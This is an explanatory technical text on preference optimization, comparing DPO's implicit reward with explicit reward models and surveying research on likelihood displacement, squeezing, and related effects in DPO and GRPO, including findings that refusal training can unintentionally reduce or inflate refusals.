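### Two reward models from the same pairs

To find out what else the implicit reward relies on, researchers have compared it with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Each scores the answers in pairs it hasn't seen, and its accuracy is how often it scores the preferred answer higher.

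Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so neither kind of reward had an advantage. On the other five datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

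When the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on Anthropic's dialogues, its implicit reward did better than the explicit model on held-out dialogues but worse on the other datasets. The implicit reward scored 75.3% on the held-out dialogues, against 71.7% for the explicit model, and 66.3% on the other datasets, against 68.3%.

Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the answers separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the same kind of prompts and had newer Llama models write the answers. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

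There were exceptions. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward did better than the explicit reward model on two of the five other datasets. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, by 60.1% to 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

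The gap looks much larger in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 55.4 on average. An explicit reward model from the same Llama family scored 68.0, and the best one tested scored 70.0. These models learned from different data, so how the reward is computed may explain only part of the difference.

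### Exact words and hidden representations

The two kinds of reward can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet still generalize differently. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the implicit reward depending more on the exact words of an answer.

A language model turns text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model takes the representation of the prompt and whole answer together, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The implicit reward instead uses the probability of every token in the answer.

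Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other, unseen answer. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the representations fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

η × g × h_new · (h_preferred − h_dispreferred)

Here each h is the model's representation of an answer together with its prompt, η is the learning rate, and g is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The dot product is positive if the new answer's representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. The new answer can therefore gain reward even if it shares no words with the preferred answer.

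For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new answer and a token in a training answer. Each term compares the representations of the text before the two tokens and multiplies the result by a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s

The first part, m, is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The second, p, is the probability of the new token in the training answer's context, and the third, q, is the probability of the training token in the new answer's context. The last part, s, measures how much the next-token distributions in the two contexts overlap.

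Suppose "film" and "movie" each have a 40% chance in both contexts, with the remaining 20% spread thinly over many other words. Then s is about 0.32. If the preferred answer and the new one both use "film", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32, or 0.52. If the preferred answer uses "film" and the new one uses "movie", ρ is −0.48. When the contexts are similar, training on the preferred answer therefore raises the reward for "film" and lowers it for "movie", because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other. Training on a dispreferred answer has the opposite effects, so a bad answer in different words can gain reward.

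Razin and colleagues then prove a stronger result for answers that are a single token long. Suppose a model is trained on pairs in which "Yes" beats "No" and tested on "Sure" against "Nope". An explicit reward model ranks the new pair correctly if the representations of "Sure" and "Nope" differ in the same way as those of "Yes" and "No". A DPO step, however, changes only the logits of "Yes" and "No", so the probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" can change only by the same factor. Their implicit rewards both start at zero, so they stay equal throughout training, and the implicit model's accuracy on them is no better than chance.

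Real training also changes the representations, and real answers are longer, so Razin and colleagues tested the theory. They took prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement and wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed. Training always favoured agreement. Across four small models, explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrased answers, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

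An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, which means the implicit rewards almost always ranked the paraphrases in the reverse of the order the labels intended. However, with only eight training answers, a model could easily overfit to particular words. Ordinary preference data are much more varied.

### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

The more realistic test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The training data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 compares answers from several chatbots. Razin and colleagues tested changes of wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish, and changes of domain by using mathematics and code problems. They also trained a second set of models on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical answers. For these models, a different set of mathematics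 problems served as the change of wording, and general chat and code were the new domains.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
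| RewardMATH | Changed domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for the second set of models fit the theory well. Both kinds of reward model learned the original mathematics data almost perfectly, but only the explicit reward models generalized to the other mathematics problems. Neither kind generalized much beyond mathematics.

The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The explicit reward models were more accurate on reworded answers, but they lost more accuracy when the wording changed, about 9 points compared with 4 for the implicit ones. The explicit models had their largest advantage on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the test answers, which resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it makes the rewording test less decisive, because even the original test answers are already reworded to some extent.

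The implicit reward's 10-point lead on mathematics and code shows that the explicit model isn't always the better judge of unfamiliar material. Razin and colleagues predicted only that explicit models would have no special advantage under a change of domain, and they leave open why the implicit reward did better. In Lin and colleagues' tests on RewardBench's reasoning questions, a Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% with its implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit model, but when the same model was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward led by almost 12 points. The result evidently depends heavily on the choice of training data and model.

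Razin and colleagues' experiments did not support two simpler explanations for the gap. One is that the implicit reward uses representations of unfinished answers, which may be misleading, but explicit reward models that were also trained on those representations didn't show the same weakness. The other is that the implicit reward includes a reference model, but removing it didn't close the gap.

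The misfit Gopalan and colleagues describe, in which the policy can't express the true reward, could also contribute. The accuracy comparisons don't separate the misfit's effect from that of the dependence on wording.

### Is judging easier than generating?

The main alternative explanation is that DPO has a harder task, because it trains one model to both judge and generate answers, while an explicit reward model only has to judge them. Judging is often easier than generating, as when a reader can recognize a good proof but couldn't write one.

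Swamy and colleagues extend this idea to explain why RLHF often beats DPO, even though the two have the same optima under ideal conditions. If judging follows a simpler rule than generating, a reward model can learn it from fewer preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but correspond to no simple rule. Rewriting a policy as a reward doesn't make DPO's search easier, because the model's next-token scores already have to reflect how the rest of the answer will go.

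The evidence comes from summarization with Pythia models. An explicit reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs than an implicit reward with no reference model, and adding the reference model lowered the implicit reward's accuracy further. Judging summaries also seemed simple, because a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

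In other experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a DPO policy improved when they trained it further on its own answers, ranked by an explicit reward model. If it improved because judging answers is easier than generating them, the improvement should vanish when the two are equally hard. To test this, they first cut the task down to two-word summaries, which are easier to generate, and the improvement shrank to about 1 point at most.

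They then replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a human-written summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra training brought no improvement.

The hypothesis passed both tests, but Razin and colleagues' explanation could also account for the ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L measures exact word matches, so an implicit reward's dependence on exact words should do little harm on that test.

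*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, also argues that DPO's task is harder. It reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens slow learning. It proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns logits into log-probabilities that compete with one another. This also makes sense under Razin and colleagues' theory, because with fixed representations, removing the step would reduce ρ to m, so "movie" would no longer lose reward when "film" gained it. But "movie" wouldn't gain any either, so the reward would still depend on exact words.

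Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can judge answers well even if its policy can't generate good ones. One such policy is the reference model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by exp(δ/β) and all probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. Its implicit reward is δ points higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one, so it ranks them perfectly. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct answer, the new policy's chance is only about one in 45 million.

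One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one can be extremely hard. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The same Pythia model generated no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

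This is strong evidence against the claim that a model must learn to generate answers before its implicit reward can judge them. The theorem alone doesn't address the argument by Swamy and colleagues, which is about how many pairs a model needs, because it shows that a suitable policy exists without showing how easily training finds it. The experiment does address that argument, since both kinds of reward learned from the same pairs. But it is a single artificial task in which every answer rearranges the same set of points, so it doesn't test paraphrases.

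The disagreement between the two groups is also narrower than it seems. Swamy and colleagues use the difficulty of generating answers to explain both why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF and why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that it may help explain the first but reject it as an explanation of the second.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

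The route-finding model is an extreme example of how little we can learn about a policy from its ranking accuracy. The implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model, so an answer can rank first and still almost never be generated. This helps explain why Rafailov and colleagues found so little connection between ranking accuracy and win rate.

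Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. A one-point lead counts the same as a ten-point lead, even though the larger one produces a policy that favours the better answer far more strongly. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models separated answers more widely than implicit ones did, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Earlier work by Razin and others found that wider gaps make reinforcement learning easier.

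A wrong ranking does not always harm the policy. For example, it is harmless if training makes "film" more likely and "movie" less likely. It matters more if training against one wording of a dangerous answer makes another wording more likely. The paraphrase experiment suggests this can happen, but Razin and colleagues measured the scores of given answers, not the answers the policies went on to write.

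Accuracy is a better guide when the score is used to choose between answers. When Swamy and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, more accurate reward models led to better summaries. Lin and colleagues likewise got a better policy when they used an explicit reward model, rather than the implicit reward, to label new answers for further training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on removing a bias such as length. No score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature or one that goes too far and lowers quality. This holds even if the true reward of every test answer is known, because the difference appears only in the answers the new policy writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out both failures. They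 recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, sampling its answers, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

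## Likelihood displacement: when the preferred answer becomes less likely

A policy can rank every training pair correctly and still become less likely to write the preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The lost probability goes to other answers, which in some experiments were opposite in meaning to the preferred ones.

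### How the loss falls while both answers lose probability

Each DPO update pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the dispreferred answer's down. But the loss depends only on the gap between them, so the loss can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the dispreferred one 10%. With β at 1, two policies that start from that reference model compare as follows:

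| Policy | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Doubles the preferred answer | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Halves the preferred answer | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.18 |

The policy that halves the preferred answer's probability has the lowest loss, because it cuts the dispreferred answer's probability tenfold. It also shifts another 29% of the total probability to answers outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* also reports this shift toward answers outside the data in a real language model.

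These figures show that the loss permits displacement, but not why training would cause it. In a lookup table, where answers share no parameters, a training step on one pair always makes the preferred answer more likely. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires answers to share parameters, as they do in a language model.

Razin and colleagues say that likelihood displacement has occurred on a dataset if training reduces the loss but also lowers the preferred answers' average log-probability. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are substantially worse.

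### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which displacement occurs. They used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees, and each answer is a single token. They trained three models with SFT for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

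| Model | Training preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
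| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "sure" |

The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama-3-8B had moved from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which a user would hardly notice. Gemma-2B's much smaller fall on "No" was worse, because some of the probability went to "yes". The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which occurred when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings.

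Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition among many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. This experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, so displacement doesn't require competition among examples or tokens. Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO. Training on a single prompt is very unlike normal practice, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often displacement is catastrophic in ordinary training.

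### Why "Yes" gains

A language model predicts the next token from a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Every logit depends on the same hidden state, so training can't change one without changing others.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the vectors have two numbers each. The output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The hidden state starts at (0, 0), which makes every logit zero and every probability one third. To keep the example simple, training changes only the hidden state.

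A DPO step that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is (−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1). After one full step in that direction, the logits and probabilities are:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.12 |
| Never | −2 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.87 |

The logit of "No" is now two points higher than that of "Never", and with β at 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. But the logit of "No" hasn't changed, because the step is perpendicular to its vector. The step mostly moved the hidden state away from "Never", and "Yes" lies in that direction.

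Razin and colleagues found that in real models, the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' output vectors often has a large component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector. They prove that the preferred token's probability falls faster the more closely its vector aligns with the dispreferred token's. It also falls faster if the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference, and the tokens whose vectors align most with it gain the most probability. Since a token's output vector partly encodes its meaning, subtracting the vectors of two tokens with similar meanings can leave a direction that has little to do with either meaning.

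### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers the hidden states matter too, because the model computes a new one before each token. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to this case and derive a measure of how similar two answers are to a given model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With S₊ for the sum of the hidden states the model uses to predict the preferred answer's tokens, and S₋ for the same sum over the dispreferred answer,

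CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

If S₊ is (2, 0) and S₋ is (3, 0), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If S₋ is (0, 3) instead, the score is −4. A higher score should mean more displacement. The score can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, because a one-token answer depends only on the hidden state after the prompt. Both sums equal that vector, so the score is zero and only the output vectors can cause displacement.

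CHES considerably simplifies the underlying theorem, which treats hidden states as if training could set them freely and gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because most were positive in the models and datasets they examined.

The simplified score still predicted displacement well. For each model, the researchers ranked all the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five subsets of 512 pairs centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and trained the model separately on each. The higher the scores in a subset, the more its preferred answers lost probability, without exception. On the subsets with the lowest scores, preferred answers became more likely. The results were similar on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

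Edit distance and the dot product of the two answers' final hidden states, both more obvious measures of similarity, failed the same test. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and earlier work had suggested it as a cause of displacement. For most subsets chosen by these measures, preferred answers became more likely, and in the few where they became less likely, the drop was small. Displacement therefore doesn't come from the two answers sharing most of their words.

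CHES scores also depend on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so a longer dispreferred answer usually raises the score. A developer who discarded high-scoring pairs would tend to discard those in which people chose the shorter answer, which could strengthen DPO's bias toward longer answers. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized score when they filtered data.

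### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues found the most worrying result when they tried to make two chat models safer. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own answers.

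The training aimed only to make the models refuse, but refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. This differs from the partial loss of helpfulness that safety training often causes.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. These pairs rank one refusal above another, as in preferring "No" to "Never", but training on them partly moves the model away from refusing at all. Choosing the preferred answer at random when both answers were of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals wasn't the cause.

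Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, but training only on pairs in which both answers complied did too, so the pairs of refusals weren't solely responsible. The second result is easier to explain, since the preferred answer in those pairs is itself harmful, and a developer could easily discard such pairs.

General preference training doesn't usually go this badly. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Refusal is a harder case because the good and bad answers fall into two clear groups, and the data mostly compared answers within one group.

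### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes displacement to training that lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to the other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

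Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%. A step of size 1 to lower the probability of the 1% token changes the probabilities to 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The two middle tokens lose more than half their probability, although the step didn't target them. A step of the same size against the 90% token changes the original probabilities to 88.6%, 5.7%, 4.5% and 1.1%, so the probability it loses is spread much more evenly among the other tokens.

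Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple classifier, the penalized token must lose probability and the most likely of the other tokens must gain some. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalized token is less likely. Both conditions are common in DPO, because language models concentrate probability on a few options for most tokens, and preference datasets often contain answers written by people or other models.

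This account is complicated by the fact that DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. When both pushes act on the same next-token distribution, the parts proportional to each token's probability cancel, and only the two tokens' logits change, as in a lookup table. But once the answers diverge, the pushes act on different contexts, and those parts no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in real training.

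None of the tracked answers similar to the preferred and dispreferred ones became more likely during DPO. The lost probability presumably went to whatever the model already favoured most, which could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference training. The decline was worse in models that had more SFT beforehand, as one would expect if SFT concentrates probability on fewer answers.

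*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred answers to which the model already assigns low probability. It attributes the effect to training that pushes down the probability of these answers without regulation, rather than to preference optimization itself.

Squeezing and CHES imply that different pairs are dangerous. Squeezing should be worst when the dispreferred answer is improbable, whereas CHES is high when the model represents both answers similarly. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both answers themselves, so improbable answers are unlikely to have started the problem. Squeezing could still have added to it as the dispreferred answers became less probable.

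Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer another explanation, but it relies on derivatives with respect to probabilities, whereas training adjusts parameters. As the dispreferred answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability becomes very large, while the derivative for the preferred answer shrinks. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing bad answers. However, a given parameter change moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the growth. In terms of log-probabilities, DPO's gradient always gives the two answers equal and opposite weights, and both weights shrink as the gap between the answers' log-probabilities widens.

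Their toy experiment is more informative than the derivation. They trained a small neural network on four prompts with ten possible answers. The preferred answers became more likely at first, then less likely over 2,000 epochs, while answers outside the data gained probability. A developer who checks for displacement only early in training could therefore miss it.

### The case for expecting some decline

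Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that falling likelihoods are what one should expect from DPO. Their argument uses an identity. For answers drawn from the reference model,

average of β ln(π/π_ref) = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average implicit reward on these answers is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. This holds even for an optimal policy. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the optimal policy raised the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.73, while the average implicit reward on the reference model's answers fell from 0 to −0.12.

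Developers often build the reference model by SFT on the preferred answers alone. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall too. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of both answers fell while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred answers' rewards stayed above zero.

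This is a good reason not to treat every fall in the preferred answer's likelihood as a malfunction. But the identity doesn't determine how large the fall should be or which answers should become more likely. It applies equally to a useful change and to one that makes "Yes" replace "No". SFT can't be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurred in base models that had not gone through it.

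Rafailov and colleagues do not show that models improve more when the likelihoods they assign fall more. They warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated answers, which could cause overfitting. Their disagreement with Razin and colleagues is therefore fairly narrow, since both groups accept that a decline can be harmless.

The identity holds however the policy was trained. If PPO starts from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers and then changes it, the average log-probability of those answers should fall too. So a mild decline would not by itself be a defect of direct methods.

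### Choosing more distinct pairs

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. As expected, pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so they were more likely to be excluded.

DPO also worked on a separate set of "gold" answers, which came from a range of models and were labeled by human raters. Preferred answers in that set became more likely during training, and refusal rates didn't drop. DPO can therefore succeed or fail at the same task depending on which answers it compares.

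However, filtering worked only when it removed at least 85% of the pairs. When it removed fewer, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset. Losing that much data may be acceptable when training refusals, where one clear contrast teaches most of what the model needs, but people also want models to learn subtle differences between two good answers.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, a method meant to keep the similar pairs without training on them in the usual way. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the results into an update. The DPO loss does not require the preferred answer to become more likely. The paper reports better length-adjusted win rates than existing direct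 methods on several model families, and likelihood measurements consistent with less displacement.

### Anchoring the preferred answer

Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers directly counters the drop in their likelihood. In the refusal experiment, it stopped refusal rates from dropping but raised them less than filtering did. An SFT term can keep one refusal likely while the rest of the update still moves the model away from refusals in general.

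*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that much can still go wrong when preferred answers stay about as likely as before. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial filings, using a length-normalized DPO loss with an SFT term. Across eight runs, the preferred answers' implicit rewards stayed roughly flat, and more than 96% of the reward gap between preferred and dispreferred answers came from making the dispreferred ones less likely.

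Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and by 30 points at assigning questions to one of five categories. On this last task, the correct labels became about four times less likely per token. The preference data had no examples of the task, and most of its preferred answers were long passages of analysis, very unlike a bare label.

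The SFT term didn't prevent this damage, and Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so we can't tell whether it reduced the damage. An SFT term protects the answers it trains on, but the model may still lose its answers to prompts outside the dataset.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is subtracted from the log-ratio margin h inside the DPO loss:

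DPO-Positive loss = −ln σ(β[h − λ × max(0, ln(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)))])

In the example with a 40% preferred answer, with λ set to 5, the policy that halves the preferred answer's probability has a loss of 2.0, up from 0.18. That is now higher than the loss of the unchanged model. The policy that doubles the probability keeps its loss of 0.41. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to make both answers less likely, but it adds a setting to tune and doesn't control which other answers lose probability when the preferred one gains.

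### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of likelihood displacement in the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. The penalty is supposed to cover every possible answer, but they prove that the DPO loss is the same if the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset.

The difference matters because of the shape of the penalty. Let t be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is a weighted sum of t ln t, which is smallest when t is about 0.37. The ratios average 1 over all answers, so they can't all be that low, but the policy can cut both answers in a pair to about 37% of their original probability. Pipano and colleagues show that if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best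 policy under the restricted penalty cuts both at least that far.

Their method, SquaredPO, replaces t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is smallest when t is 1 and the answer's probability hasn't changed. An answer's score then becomes

score = β × (ln t)/t

This acts like DPO's β ln t with a β that grows as an answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its effective β doubles, which should strengthen the pull back toward the reference model.

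The score peaks when t is about 2.7, so once a preferred answer has become about 2.7 times as likely, the loss starts to lower its probability again. For a 100-token answer, a 1% rise in each token's probability is enough to reach the peak. SquaredPO may therefore resist displacement partly by limiting change of any kind.

The experiments are consistent with that reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Preferred answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers whose likelihood fell in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the original model's 34.7% of the time, and SquaredPO's 51.0% of the time. SquaredPO avoided the deterioration but hardly improved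 on the original model. After one epoch, DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and SquaredPO used settings chosen for DPO.

Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that, in their analysis, moving the minimum to 1 is necessary to prevent displacement, but they haven't shown that it is sufficient. Their proofs also describe optimal policies, so we can infer little from them about how probability moves during a short training run.

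### Displacement with too many refusals

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that displacement during safety training can also accompany the opposite problem, excessive refusal. They applied SFT on general instructions to base models from eight families, then trained the models on a safety preference dataset. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses labels for whether each answer is safe, were among the best methods at resisting harmful requests. But the models also refused harmless requests more often and gave worse answers in general. The paper plots likelihoods for a Gemma-2 model, in which both methods made the preferred answers much less likely.

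So a developer can't tell from a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood whether a model will refuse too little or too much. The two experiments used different data, which is a plausible reason for their different results, although neither paper tests it. Pairs that contrast a safe answer with a harmful one should push a model toward refusal, unlike pairs of two refusals.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a separate penalty for moving either answer's probability away from the reference model, in either direction. It prevented most of the decline and resisted harmful requests almost as well as DPO, with fewer unnecessary refusals. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because they tuned its settings with their own tests but ran the other methods with published defaults.

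### Displacement in reinforcement learning

If displacement comes from lowering the probability of bad answers in a model with shared parameters, reinforcement learning should be able to cause it too. Researchers have found it in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many developers use to train models on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

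GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and scores them. It then weights each answer by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers that of every token in the incorrect ones. With rewards like these, GRPO in effect learns a preference for the correct answers over the incorrect ones.

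Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one mathematics question at a time, resetting the model after each. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely. In two small Qwen models, the correct answers to many questions became only very slightly more likely. The paper calls both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement". This definition is looser than the one for DPO, which requires the likelihood to fall.

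The questions with the smallest gains often had incorrect answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. An incorrect answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left 29 out of the final set and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes all the answer's tokens equally, including the correct steps it shares with good answers. The theory behind this result extends Razin and colleagues' theorem about similar hidden states.

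Removing GRPO's penalties on incorrect answers made the likelihood of correct ones rise much more on most questions. But it also lowered a Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, so the penalties were useful overall. This suggests that in GRPO, as in DPO, making correct answers more likely does not necessarily improve performance. Deng and colleagues did better by weakening the penalty only on tokens that their theory identified as harmful, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 33.9% to 36.3%.

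*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes SFT, DPO and GRPO in one framework. It notes that GRPO differs in replacing its training answers at every iteration. This ought to help, because if training makes "Yes" more likely when "No" is correct, GRPO will soon sample "Yes" and penalize it. DPO can't detect the error because "Yes" isn't in its dataset.

But fresh samples don't always stop the decline. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. In one run, the correct answers became steadily less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After that, their likelihood dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. All four models they tested with standard GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

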